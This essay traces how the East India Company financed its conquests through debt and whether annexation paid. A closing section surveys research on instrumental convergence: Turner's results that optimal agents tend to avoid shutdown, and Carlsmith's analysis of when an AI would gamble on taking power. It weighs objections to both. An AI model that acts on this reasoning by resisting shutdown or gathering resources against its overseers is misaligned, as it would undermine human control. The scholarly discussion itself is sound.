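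The Company had also borrowed on behalf of the British state. In June 1808 ministers asked the House of Commons for £1.5 million to repay the Company for what it had spent "in the public service", according to Hansard. The settlement allowed for interest at the Indian rate. Lord Folkestone objected and moved to reduce the payment to five pounds. The Company had petitioned Parliament for help, and in February 1809 Robert Dundas, Henry's son, had the House reappoint a committee to examine the Company's finances.

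The revenue accounts don't show how much of the interest in 1809–10 came from the wars that won the new lands, but these figures help set a limit. The Company owed about £8 million in 1793, roughly a quarter of what it owed in 1809. Wars fought after 1793 can therefore account for at most about three-quarters of the interest, and probably a good deal less, because the Company also borrowed for trade. Some of the 1793 debt came from the war of 1790–92 with Tipu.

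### How heavy was the debt?

Roy puts the Company's interest-bearing debt at 120 percent of its revenue in 1793, more than 300 percent in 1809 and 200 percent in 1833, citing the Select Committee of 1810 for the first two figures. The official accounts do not support the 1809 figure. The Indian debt at interest was £27.1 million on 30 April 1809, or 164 percent of the following year's gross revenue of £16.5 million. Adding the floating debt raises this to 187 percent.

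Using net revenue does not explain Roy's higher figure. Net revenue was £12.9 million in 1807–08, and even the total debt was only 240 percent of that. The ratio passes 300 percent if the interest-bearing debt is divided by the £8.6 million that came from the original possessions alone, so Roy's figure may leave out revenue from the ceded and conquered countries, though this is a guess. If it does, it counts the debts of conquest but omits the revenue, which would make the Company look much weaker than it was.

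Lord Stanley, the first Secretary of State for India, gave Parliament a longer series in 1859. The table adds figures for 1793, with debt from Banerjea and revenue from Dutt, and for 1809, from the House of Lords. The rows do not all count exactly the same debts. The sums are in millions of pounds, and revenue is gross.

| Year | Debt | Revenue | Debt as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1793 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 97% |
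| 1800 | 16.6 | 9.2 | 180% |
| 1809 | 27.1 | 16.5 | 164% |
| 1820 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 174% |
| 1830 | 45.0 | 21.9 | 205% |
| 1840 | 33.8 | 19.5 | 173% |
| 1856–57 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 168% |

The debt grew much faster than revenue in the 1790s and then at about the same pace as revenue for half a century. Stanley concluded that the burden had not increased since 1800. Banerjea objects that single years a decade apart are a weak basis for comparison, and that the same debt weighed more heavily on a poor population than on a rich one. The Company also contributed a good deal to the fall between 1830 and 1840 by using £9.9 million of its commercial assets to pay off Indian debt when its trade ended.

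For most of this period, the Company owed its lenders somewhat less than two years of its gross revenue. In 1809–10 it spent 13 percent of its gross revenue on interest, or about a sixth of its net revenue, half the share that the Peshwa had spent on debt in the 1760s.

### Why the interest fell by a third

By 1811–12 the interest had fallen from £2.16 million to £1.46 million, although the Company's revenue had hardly changed. Most of the saving came from a lower rate. The Journal of the House of Lords gives the average rate on the Indian debt as 8 percent in April 1809 and 6 percent in April 1814. Banerjea dates the change to 1809–10, when the Bengal government cut the interest on a large part of its debt from 10 and 8 percent to 6. The saving appears in the accounts about a year later, and the interest for 1810–11 was still £2.20 million.

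The debt at interest also fell, from £27.1 million in April 1809 to £24.2 million in April 1811. At the old rate of 8 percent, that reduction would have saved about £230,000 a year. The other £470,000 or so, two-thirds of the total saving, came from the drop in the rate to 6 percent.

Some of the debt had probably only moved from India to Britain. The Company's bond debt in Britain, which paid 5 percent interest, rose from £4.2 million in 1808 to £6.6 million in 1812, nearly as much as its debt in India fell. Dundas's plan was thus partly carried out twenty years late, after peace had returned and interest rates in Calcutta had fallen.

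In 1809–10, interest absorbed 84 percent of the revenue left after the Company had paid for its army and civil government. Two years later it absorbed 44 percent. The lower interest rate saved £700,000, which was more than the Company's net gain from taking half of Awadh, so a state that relied on borrowing could gain as much from a fall in interest rates as from a new province.

### Did debt drive annexation?

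The argument for debt-driven annexation has three steps:

1. A war leaves the state with a debt and a larger army.
2. The interest and the soldiers' pay fall due every year, so the state needs a larger permanent income.
3. The state cannot raise enough from the land it already has, so it annexes more.

Officials repeatedly confirmed the first step of this argument. Wellesley expected most of the new spending to be permanent. When Cornwallis returned to India in 1805 to replace him, he reported that every part of the army, even in its stationary positions, was "suffering severe distress from an accumulation of arrears".

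The Company also had a real need for income, since it would have lost its soldiers if it had stopped paying them and its credit if it had stopped paying interest.

The evidence for the last step is much weaker. A plan to pay the Company's debts by annexation would most likely appear in Wellesley's minute of 1798, but the remedies Banerjea reports from it are a loan, silver, spending cuts and minor taxes. Roy notes that most politicians in London opposed conquest for at least thirty years after Plassey because they thought it was against the interests of a trading company. They did not see it as a way to pay the Company's creditors.

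The timing also fits badly with the idea that debt drove annexation, because the Company did not take the most land when it owed the most. After the wars of the early 1780s it owed about £8 million in India, yet it fought no new war until 1790. It made its great gains between 1799 and 1803, when its debt was still well below its peak. From 1806 to 1814 the debt stood near £30 million, the highest it had ever been, and the Company took no large territory from any Indian ruler. In 1805 and 1806, with its troops unpaid, it returned land to Scindia and the raja of Berar.

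The cost of an army did lead to annexation in Awadh, Hyderabad and Baroda. But in these cases the Indian ruler owed the debt or subsidy to the Company, which took land as a lender takes security.

The Company's own debts probably made it a harsher creditor, even if they did not lead it to war. Without them, it might have let a nawab's arrears build up or withdrawn its troops, but it was borrowing at 10 percent to pay those troops and was much less willing to wait. No document quoted here proves the connection, however, and Wellesley also had military reasons for wanting to replace the army of Awadh.

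### The alternative was to spend less

The simplest objection to the argument is that a government in debt can cut its spending. The Company did this several times. In 1785 and 1786 Macpherson claimed to have saved £1.2 million a year on establishments, though his successor, Cornwallis, called most of it a "delusion". Cornwallis also saved money on contracts, salt and remittances, but London refused his proposal to abolish nearly the whole establishment at Bombay. The accounts showed a surplus of £5.6 million over the five years of peace after 1792.

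Economy was tried hardest after Wellesley's recall. Cornwallis died within months of his return, but his successor, George Barlow, disbanded irregular troops, cut almost every department and ordered Madras and Bombay to do the same. The deficit fell from £3.2 million in 1806–07 to £0.3 million in 1807–08 and £26,000 in 1808–09. Lord Minto, who followed Barlow, kept the Company out of large wars in India. The Journal of the House of Lords shows the effect between 1809–10 and 1811–12, in millions of pounds:

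| | 1809–10 | 1811–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | 16.55 | 16.69 |
| Army in Bengal and Madras | 6.59 | 5.75 |
| Interest | 2.16 | 1.46 |
| Surplus in India after interest | 0.41 | 1.84 |

Revenue grew by less than 1 percent, and the surplus more than quadrupled. The Company did not need another province to pay its creditors.

Payments in England, however, turned most of these Indian surpluses back into deficits. Eight years of saving stopped the debt from growing but repaid almost none of it. In April 1814 the total Indian debt was £30.9 million, the same as five years before.

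Barlow and Minto could balance the accounts in India only because Wellesley had already taken the land. The new lands and subsidies brought in £5.8 million after local charges in 1809–10, more than three times the surplus of 1811–12. Once the Company had annexed the land, it could not give up much of it without failing to pay its creditors or dismissing a large part of its army, although debt had not forced it to annex in the first place.

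Minto's successor, the Marquess of Hastings (no relation of Warren Hastings), drew a more warlike conclusion. In 1815 he wrote to London that superior power had won the Company its "mines of wealth", and that "by preponderance of power alone could they be retained". His wars against Nepal and the Marathas added £8.9 million to the debt by 1820.

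## Whether conquest paid, and where the loop stalled

The India Board's account in the Journal of the House of Lords gives yearly figures from 1809–10 to 1826–27, so it covers the last Maratha war and the first war with Burma. The table shows selected years, in millions of pounds. The receipts are from subsidies and gained territory, minus local charges, and the last column is the overall surplus or deficit after interest and payments in England.

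| Year | Receipts | Military charges | Interest | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813–14 | 6.15 | 7.04 | 1.54 | +0.65 |
| 1816–17 | 6.53 | 8.85 | 1.72 | −0.31 |
| 1818–19 | 7.56 | 10.45 | 1.67 | −1.32 |
| 1821–22 | 7.99 | 9.15 | 1.93 | +0.68 |
| 1822–23 | 7.70 | 8.41 | 1.69 | +1.53 |
| 1823–24 | 7.65 | 8.66 | 1.65 | −0.73 |
| 1825–26 | 7.69 | 12.88 | 1.58 | −4.86 |
| 1826–27 | 8.34 | 11.31 | 1.75 | −2.48 |

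The Company ended only five or six of the eighteen years with a surplus: 1811–12, 1813–14, the three years from 1820–21, and possibly 1814–15. The last is uncertain because the account gives a result of £147,677 without marking it as a surplus or a deficit. The other columns add up to a small deficit, and Banerjea also lists a deficit. But in the next two years the stated result is about £200,000 better than the columns imply, and the same gap in 1814–15 would turn that year's small deficit into a surplus.

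The Company ran a deficit in 1823–24 only because it paid the Nizam of Hyderabad £1,201,201 to end the tribute of £72,072 a year that it owed him for the Northern Circars. Without that payment, it would have had a surplus of £0.47 million. (The table leaves the payment out of the receipts.) The price was the sum that would earn £72,072 a year at 6 percent, so the Company was replacing the tribute with a debt of equal value.

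### The last Maratha war

Between 1816–17 and 1821–22, yearly net receipts from the Maratha lands, central India and the Gaikwad's enlarged cession rose by £1.51 million. Military charges rose by £0.31 million, and Bombay, which now governed most of the Peshwa's country, spent another £0.23 million a year on civil government, excluding its opium purchases. That left the Company £0.97 million a year better off before interest.

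The war cost about £4.3 million, counting all the Company's army spending from 1817 to 1821 above the 1816–17 level. Yearly interest rose by £0.21 million, so the gain was more than four times the added interest.

However, starting from 1816–17 makes the result look better, because the army was still large from the war with Nepal, which had ended in spring 1816. Between 1813–14, the last year of peace, and 1821–22, yearly military charges rose by £2.11 million. Receipts from gained territory rose by £1.85 million, or about £2.11 million with a rough allowance for Cuttack, whose receipts clerks in Calcutta had moved to another heading. By this measure, the revenue from new land covered the increase in military charges but left nothing over.

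A year later the Company had cut the army's cost to £8.41 million. The gain since 1813–14, after Bombay's extra civil costs, was then about £0.24 million a year, against £0.16 million of extra interest. This comparison is harsh because it also counts the cost of the Nepal war against the new land. The Maratha war probably paid for itself, but the margin depended on how far the Company could reduce its army afterwards.

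### Burma

The first Burmese war, from 1824 to 1826, fell far short of paying for itself. The Burmese government gave up Arakan and the Tenasserim coast, abandoned its claims to Assam, and promised a crore of rupees, or £1 million, towards the cost of the war. The India Board's clerks entered the indemnity instalments as revenue, and these made up £553,139 of the £623,875 they listed under Burma for 1826–27.

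For 1827–28 the India Board expected £138,156 of ordinary revenue from Arakan and Tenasserim. Local charges would take £112,636, leaving £25,520 to pay for the garrison, the general government and the interest on the war debt. That sum could have covered a year's interest on about £510,000 of debt at 5 percent.

Over the three years to 1826–27 the Company spent £8.9 million more on its army than it would have at the 1823–24 rate, and its overall deficits came to £10.4 million. Some of the extra army spending went on the siege of Bharatpur, a fortified state west of Agra, in the winter of 1825–26. But even if Bharatpur accounted for half of this and the Burmese paid their indemnity of one crore rupees in full, the interest on the rest would have been nearly seven times what the conquered provinces yielded.

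The historian Douglas Peers, in *Between Mars and Mammon* (1995), traces both campaigns to the army's place in the government, since neither looks strategically vital or economically desirable at first sight. British officials thought their rule so precarious that the army had to come first even in peacetime. Many also expected wars to be profitable. A former military auditor general of Bengal wrote that a war in India could bring new territory and revenue, and sometimes an indemnity. Peers concludes that these hopes "generally proved illusory" but persisted because of memories of the windfall after Plassey and Buxar. This fits Van Evera's idea that governments often overrate how much one conquest will help them make the next.

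The directors in London were more sceptical and judged military spending by profit and loss. Their attempts to control it mostly failed, because letters took months to arrive and officials in India could nearly always cite a threat on the frontier to justify it.

### Surpluses between wars

In 1809–10, receipts from gained territory covered 73 percent of the army's cost. The share reached 92 percent in 1822–23, then fell to 69 percent in 1826–27, excluding the Burmese indemnity. Although 1826–27 was still partly a war year, the Company had fought three large wars since 1809 without lastingly improving this ratio. Some of its earlier gains were also yielding less. Net receipts from the districts Awadh ceded in 1801 fell by a third between 1818–19 and 1826–27, from £2.13 million to £1.41 million.

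Costs had risen throughout the government. The Company's average yearly spending grew from £16.5 million in 1811–14 to £25.9 million in 1825–28, and only half of the increase was military. Average revenue grew by about £6.2 million over nearly the same period. In a despatch that Banerjea quotes, the directors blamed the deficit less on wars than on "continual progressive augmentations of charge in every department", which had absorbed every addition to revenue. In the loop, G was rising in the old provinces as well as the new ones.

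The directors ordered Calcutta to cut spending by £2.9 million a year, back to its 1823–24 level. Lord William Bentinck, who became governor-general in 1828, set up committees that proposed savings of about £1 million in the army and half a million in the civil service. He also cut the field allowances of army officers, who protested loudly. The budget showed a surplus of £1.07 million in 1829–30, and three more surpluses in a row from 1835 to 1838. By 1835–36 the army cost only £6.8 million. Part of the apparent saving probably comes from a change in bookkeeping, since recorded revenue also dropped by a sixth in a single year, 1831–32.

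Banerjea counts eighteen surpluses and forty-eight deficits in the sixty-six years from 1793, though the India Board's account would add at least two surpluses before 1814. From 1814–15 to 1856–57, the last year before the rebellion, surpluses totalled £8.9 million and deficits £41.6 million. Most of the surpluses fell in three runs, in 1820–23, 1835–38 and 1849–53. Each run began in peacetime. War in Burma followed the first, and war in Afghanistan followed the second. The second Burmese war came towards the end of the third, and deficits returned in 1853–54.

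### From Afghanistan to Awadh

In 1838 the Company went to war to put a friendly ruler on the throne of Afghanistan, as a barrier against Russia. It withdrew in 1842 with no new territory. Its yearly military charges had risen from £7.1 million to £9.6 million, and they never returned to the old level.

Banerjea cites an estimate of £15 million for the whole cost of the war, but the accounts suggest a lower figure. Over the five years from 1838–39, extra military spending in India came to £8.1 million and the deficits to £7.4 million. The higher estimate may include military buildings and payments in England, which the army figures leave out. In any case, R was zero, so the Company gained nothing to offset the cost.

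The Company conquered Sind, on the lower Indus, in 1843. Its accounts include Sind's revenue in Bombay's total, which was £3.12 million in the year before the conquest and £3.15 million in 1844–45. Sind probably did not add a large revenue, though a fall in other Bombay taxes may have hidden some of what it yielded.

The next table applies one rough measure to six cases, with amounts in millions of pounds. War cost is total army spending in India above the level of the last pre-war year. Interest is 5 percent of that cost, although the Company sometimes paid a slightly lower rate. The revenue figures are not all on the same basis.

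| Case | War cost | Yearly interest | Yearly revenue gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathas, 1817–18 | 4.3 | 0.22 | 1.51, after local charges |
| Burma, 1824–26 | 8.9 | 0.45 | 0.03, after local charges |
| Afghanistan, 1838–42 | 8.1 | 0.41 | none |
| Punjab, 1845–49 | 3.4 | 0.17 | 0.23, after local spending |
| Pegu (southern Burma), 1852 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.27, gross |
| Awadh, 1856 | none | none | 1.45, gross |

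The Punjab's large early surplus did not last. In 1849–50, the first year after the annexation, its revenue was £1.29 million and its government spent £0.68 million. Revenue then stayed at about £1.3 million while spending doubled, and the province ran small deficits in 1854–55 and 1855–56. Over the eight years before the rebellion, the surplus averaged £0.23 million a year, which left about £60,000 a year for the garrison after interest.

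The garrison cost far more than that, but the Company charged most of it to Bengal. In 1857–58 the Punjab's accounts carried only £0.23 million of the £15.6 million the Company spent on its army in India. Removing the Sikh army did not save money elsewhere, since total military charges rose from £10.1 million in 1849–50 to £10.9 million in 1856–57. Annexing the Punjab therefore almost certainly lost money.

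The cheapest gains came without a war. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, took Satara, Nagpur and Jhansi when their rulers died without an heir he would recognise, and in 1856 he annexed what remained of Awadh. He put the yearly revenue of all his acquisitions at £4.33 million:

- Punjab: £1.5 million
- Awadh: £1.45 million
- districts assigned by the Nizam of Hyderabad: £0.5 million
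- Nagpur: £0.41 million
- Pegu: £0.27 million
- Satara: £0.15 million
- Jhansi: £0.05 million

Between 1850–51 and 1856–57 the Company's yearly income, after some deductions, rose by £4.4 million. About three-fifths of the increase came from the gains Dalhousie made in those years. Spending rose by £5.0 million, even though the Company had cut the yearly interest on its debt by half a million. Dalhousie blamed the deficits on public works, which he thought a government could not pay for out of ordinary income. Banerjea thinks there was a good deal of truth in this, but that it did not explain everything.

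Awadh had cost nothing to take, and it easily passes the test if the accounting stops in 1856. But many of the Bengal army's sepoys came from there, and in 1857 that army rebelled. The Company's debt grew by £10 million in a year, and Banerjea puts the eventual increase at £46 million. At 4.4 percent, the average rate on the debt in April 1858, the interest on £46 million is £2.0 million a year, more than the gross revenue Dalhousie expected from Awadh.

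How much of this cost belongs to the annexations is a matter of judgement. The MP John Bright told the House of Commons in 1859 that the rebellion was the "natural and inevitable consequence" of the annexations, but he opposed the policy, and the sepoys had other grievances. Even if the annexation of Awadh caused only three-quarters of the rebellion's cost, the interest on that share would still have exceeded the province's gross revenue.

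### Opium, tea and loans

If so many of its wars lost money, the Company needed other income to stay solvent. Opium was the most important source. The Company had a monopoly on its production and sale in Bengal and sold it for export, mainly to China. In 1809–10 it took in £0.82 million from opium and spent £0.08 million. In 1857–58 it took in £6.86 million and spent £0.95 million.

The remaining £5.9 million was well above the gross revenue of all Dalhousie's annexations, and the Company needed no garrison in China to earn it, although the British government fought China over the trade between 1839 and 1842. By Nogues-Marco's figures, opium had grown from 4 percent of gross revenue in 1787–88 to about a fifth.

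Opium revenue was partly a return on the conquest of Bengal and Bihar, where the Company could control the growers. It had to buy the drug in Malwa, a region of central India mostly under Indian princes, because it did not control the growers there. In 1822–23 Bombay spent £1.19 million on Malwa opium and sold £1.16 million worth. The Company had its largest surplus of the eighteen years in the India Board's account that same year, and owed it to its monopolies and to a smaller army. Bengal's receipts from salt and opium rose by £0.86 million, while receipts from gained territory fell by £0.29 million.

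Trade with China helped in a different way. Until 1833 the Company had the sole right to bring Chinese tea to Britain, and it used some of the profit to support its government in India. Banerjea lists how the Company covered a shortfall of £23.1 million between 1814 and 1829:

| Source | £ million |
|---|---|
| Loans raised in India | 17.3 |
| Profits and advances from the Company's trade | 5.4 |
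| Balance owed by the British government | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **24.8** |

The extra £1.8 million went into the Company's cash balances. Trade supplied 22 percent of the total. Peers also reports 22 percent, from an 1830 estimate, but as the share of the debt registered in Britain since 1815 that commercial profits had paid off.

Trade, along with land revenue and Indian lenders, helped to pay for Wellesley's wars. Cuenca Esteban (2006), in *India's contribution to the British balance of payments, 1757-1812*, calculates that Wellesley's government financed warfare with £6.7 million of silver and gold that the directors had sent from London, £2.5 million of it in 1798–1800 and £4.2 million in 1803–05. This equals about two-fifths of the growth in the Indian debt between 1799 and 1806.

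The British state mostly provided credit. Besides the rescue of 1773, it lent the Company £2.5 million in 1812, which the Company finished repaying in 1822–23. The tea monopoly Parliament granted was probably worth more than this credit. British regiments served in India, but the Company paid for them out of Indian revenue. John Wilson, a member of the Royal Asiatic Society, boasted that the wars in India "have not cost our nation a single farthing".

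Indian princes also paid part of the military cost. In 1832, according to Peers, they paid in full for four regiments of Company cavalry and sixteen battalions of Company infantry. They also kept contingents totalling 36,550 men under British officers, whom the Company could call on in a war. When the Peshwa went to war in 1817, his contingent followed its British officers instead of him. These troops reduced G in a way that the Company's accounts hardly show.

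### Who bore the cost

Indian taxpayers paid for most of this. Whether they got anything in return has long been disputed in the debate over the "drain of wealth". Dadabhai Naoroji, a Parsi cotton trader and politician, gave the fullest early account of the drain in speeches in London in 1867 and 1876, and Dutt developed it. According to Nogues-Marco, this school argued that British rule impoverished India in three ways. Heavy land taxes left peasants nothing to invest, the government spent the money on an army and officials who served British purposes, and India sent Britain goods that Britain did not pay for.

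The Company collected taxes in rupees, bought cloth or silk with them, and sold the goods in London. The weavers were paid, but with Indians' own taxes, so the country as a whole received nothing from abroad for these exports.

Fortunes made in Bengal could also reach England through China. Merchants in India sold Indian goods in Canton and lent the proceeds to the Company's agents there, in exchange for bills payable in London. The agents bought tea with the money, and the Company sold the tea and paid the bills.

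Critics doubt that these transfers explain India's poverty. Morris D. Morris argued in 1963 that India around 1800 lacked the conditions for industrial growth because farming was unproductive, transport was poor and there was no lasting political unity. He thought British rule probably helped by bringing order and a common market. Roy thinks the drain is hard to define and harder to measure, and blames India's poverty on a shortage of land and capital relative to labour. Irfan Habib objected that work of this kind, especially the *Cambridge Economic History of India* of 1983, studied a colonial economy while leaving out colonialism.

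Nogues-Marco's own figures give some support to the older view. In the 1850s Indian revenue was 8.5 percent of India's output, the same share as in Britain, but public works averaged only about 3 percent of the Company's spending. The burden on the Company's own subjects was heavier, because the output figure includes the princely states and the revenue figure does not. If output per head was the same in the princely states as in Company territory, the share was about 11 percent.

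Estimates that Nogues-Marco cites suggest that Indian incomes had been falling for two centuries before the Company's main conquests. Money flowed to Britain, but it is much harder to show that India would have industrialised, or even grown, if the money had stayed.

Cuenca Esteban estimates that net inflows from India, including the profits of reselling Indian goods to other countries, could have covered almost all of Britain's war expenses in continental Europe from 1793 to 1807. These inflows mattered because Britain was fighting France and had to pay armies and allies on the Continent in foreign money. Many historians had thought the transfer from India minor because it was small compared with British national income.

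The comparisons with national income and with foreign payments can both be right, since a small share of a country's income can be a large share of its foreign exchange. The estimates for trade with India are fairly solid, but those for Britain's overall position rest on weak evidence, as Cuenca Esteban acknowledges. The argument that Britain could not easily have replaced the Indian money depends partly on these weaker estimates.

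The drain also affects whether conquest paid. From 1828–29 to 1856–57 the Company's revenue in India exceeded its spending there, including interest, every year, even during the wars of the 1840s. The deficits appear only when its payments in England are included. Between 1839 and 1849 those payments totalled £29.2 million and the deficits £15.0 million.

The payments covered dividends, pensions, interest on bonds in London, and the pay and passage of British troops. The troops were a cost of holding India, so they belong in G. The dividends were income for shareholders, and much of the pension money went to retired officials and officers in Britain. The Company recorded all of these as costs, so a province could fail to pay for itself while the taxes raised there supported many people in England.

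## Instrumental convergence and the accumulation of resources by AI

The Company's shareholders wanted dividends, its governors wanted secure frontiers and its soldiers wanted pay, and land revenue helped with all three. Some researchers expect something similar of advanced AI. They argue that most such systems, whatever their goals, would find money, computing power and freedom from interference useful, and so would try to get them. This claim is called instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals, which they want for their own sake, would converge on the same instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else.

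Stephen Omohundro proposed the idea of instrumental convergence in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the instrumental goals that they and others have proposed, including staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own reasoning, and keeping options open.

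### The argument in four premises

Applied to resources, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI system has goals about the future.
2. More resources would help it achieve almost any such goal.
3. It can get them at a cost it finds acceptable.
4. Nothing else it values weighs enough against getting them.

If all four hold, the system will gather resources even if nobody designed it to. The argument would therefore cover a system designed to cure a disease as well as one designed to trade shares.

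Bostrom's wording is mostly about usefulness. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the step from usefulness to pursuit needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. The premises about drawbacks and competing values supply the missing argument, and most of the dispute is about them.

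### Useful, sought, and sought without limit

Thorstad also distinguishes seeking power from seeking it to a catastrophic degree. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on the claim that agents would gather power until humanity permanently lost control, which is much stronger than the claim that they would want more power.

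How much of a resource an agent acquires depends on what the next unit is worth to it. In an invented example, a system has a 10 percent chance of failing at its task, and every extra ten hours of computing time halves that chance. The first four ten-hour blocks cut it by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6 percentage points. If ten hours cost as much as a one-point reduction is worth to the system, it buys thirty hours and stops.

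An AI system with a limited goal may have no reason to stop gathering resources if they are free. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the example of a system that has made all the paperclips its designers asked for but keeps gathering resources to check its count. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would keep buying resources even at a price, because it could use them to make more paperclips. Gathering without limit therefore requires either a goal that always has a use for more resources or resources that cost almost nothing.

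### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of which actions tend to be best across many possible goals, and published it in its final form in 2021. A small decision tree shows how the result works. A system has two choices:

- Shut down, and remain in state A for ever.
- Stay on, and then choose between
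  - remaining in state B for ever, and
  - remaining in state C for ever.

The system cares only about its average reward in the long run. Suppose the three states carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and nobody knows which state has which. There are six possibilities:

| Reward in A (shut down) | Reward in B | Reward in C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
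| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, then B |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, then C |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, then B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, then C |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, although the example does not include any wish to survive. This is because staying on leads to two states and shutting down leads to only one. If staying on led to 99 states, shutting down would be best in only one case in a hundred.

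The theorems extend this counting to any environment with a finite number of states. Suppose an agent must choose irreversibly between two actions, and the futures open after one include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other. Then, for any assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the other. Turner and colleagues apply a version of this to the video game Pac-Man. The game stops for good when a ghost catches the player, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

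They also define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, the average over many possible reward functions of the best result it could get from there. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A room with two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. Ten places give 10/11 and eleven give 11/12. The second place adds 0.17 and the eleventh less than 0.01. So in this model a system nearly always gains from another option, but one that already has many would give up very little to get it.

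The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and can observe its environment completely. Real systems learn imperfect policies and see only part of their surroundings, but Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. The proof also weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick rewards at random, but think it may still be hard to pick ones that do not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

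The theorems are about options, not resources. The claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture in the paper's discussion section. The appendix also gives an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Goals about the future

Thorstad notes that many arguments that infer how AI systems will behave from what would be useful to them assume that the systems have goals and optimise them. The philosopher Adam Bales has questioned this assumption. Tarsney agrees that a language model on its own is not much of an agent. But developers can build it into a larger system that takes an objective, makes a plan and carries it out, and Tarsney expects them to do this increasingly because such systems can replace human labour.

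The system's goals must also extend far enough into the future for power to be useful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has defended the argument at length, gives the example of a system that has five minutes to fetch a coffee. Power is no use to that system unless it can gain and use it within five minutes. Developers want systems that can run a project for months or a company for a year, and such systems have more time in which extra resources could help.

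That still doesn't make the AI care what happens after the project ends. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in older versions of the argument, which tend to assume that an AI would care about the whole future of the universe.

### Whether resources help with almost any goal

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power just means the ability to get what one wants, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. In the paper *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them.

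According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that, given some constraints on what one may assume about an agent's desires, very few goals are convergent. Superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but taking power from humans could close options, because it would leave them fewer agents to deal with. Wanting to keep an option is also weaker than wanting to make it as secure as possible.

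Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the premise by defining power without reference to any particular goal. An agent's position gives it a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. One position is more powerful than another if its set contains everything in the other's and extends beyond it in every direction. Tarsney proves that any agent that maximises expected utility, and is not indifferent between all outcomes, will choose the more powerful position. It will even run a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power come closest to widening a set in every direction, though Tarsney warns that treating them this way idealises them considerably.

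Real choices are rarely so clean, because each option usually offers something that the other lacks. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can settle all these cases without information about the agent's goals. Take four possible outcomes and two positions:

- In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with a probability of 1/3.
- In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and gets each of the others with a probability of 1/6.

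An agent that hates one of the four outcomes and likes the other three equally prefers the first position, where it can rule out the one it hates. It is then certain of a good outcome, compared with a 5/6 chance in the second position. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So an agent that is easy to please will want protection against disaster, while one that is hard to please will want the means to pursue its favourite. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't say which position gives it more power.

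Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they first appear to. Both allow that agents may generally tend to keep their options open, and both deny that we can predict much about a particular agent's choices from this tendency until we know more about what that agent wants. Tarsney's result nearly settles whether an agent will choose more money over less when it has nothing to lose, but it is much less helpful when the agent has to give something up.

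### Costs and the odds of success

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) rests on the hypothesis that capable agents that plan strategically will, by default, have an incentive to gain and keep power. Carlsmith has since analysed the choice as a gamble. Let p be the agent's chance of success, S the value it places on succeeding, F the value it places on failing, and B the value of the best thing it could do without seeking power. The gamble is worth taking if:

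p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

or, rearranged, if p is greater than (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If its best alternative is worth 60, it needs a 60 percent chance of success, and if the alternative is worth 95, it needs 95 percent. If failure is instead worth −100, perhaps because its developers would delete it and undo its work, an agent whose alternative is worth 60 needs an 80 percent chance. Carlsmith adds that the agent may also object to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or hurting people, which makes S smaller.

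Carlsmith thinks the older arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and by many routes. If p is close to 1, how bad failure would be hardly matters, and even a slight preference for more power can decide the matter. If p is well below 1, the decision depends on details, some of which people can change. Better security lowers p, and a system that can get much of what it wants by cooperating has a higher B.

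Carlsmith is mainly concerned with takeover but applies the same reasoning to milder forms of power-seeking, such as acquiring somewhat more resources or resisting shutdown. These can be much less of a gamble. An agent that rents a few more hours of computing time with a budget it already controls will almost certainly succeed and has little to lose, so even a tiny gain may be enough. The premise about what the agent stands to lose is therefore easiest to satisfy for small acquisitions, which are also the least dangerous.

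Tarsney reaches a related conclusion, that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many competing powers, much like the present one. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, would tempt most agents whatever their goals. But nobody can realistically hope for it in such a world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

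An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way if anyone asked for something else. By Tarsney's definition, each of them has absolute power. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are more likely to have to take power from one another, but Tarsney leaves open when this happens. Computing power is a harder case than pizza toppings, because a chip that one system is using is unavailable to others.

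### What might weigh against it

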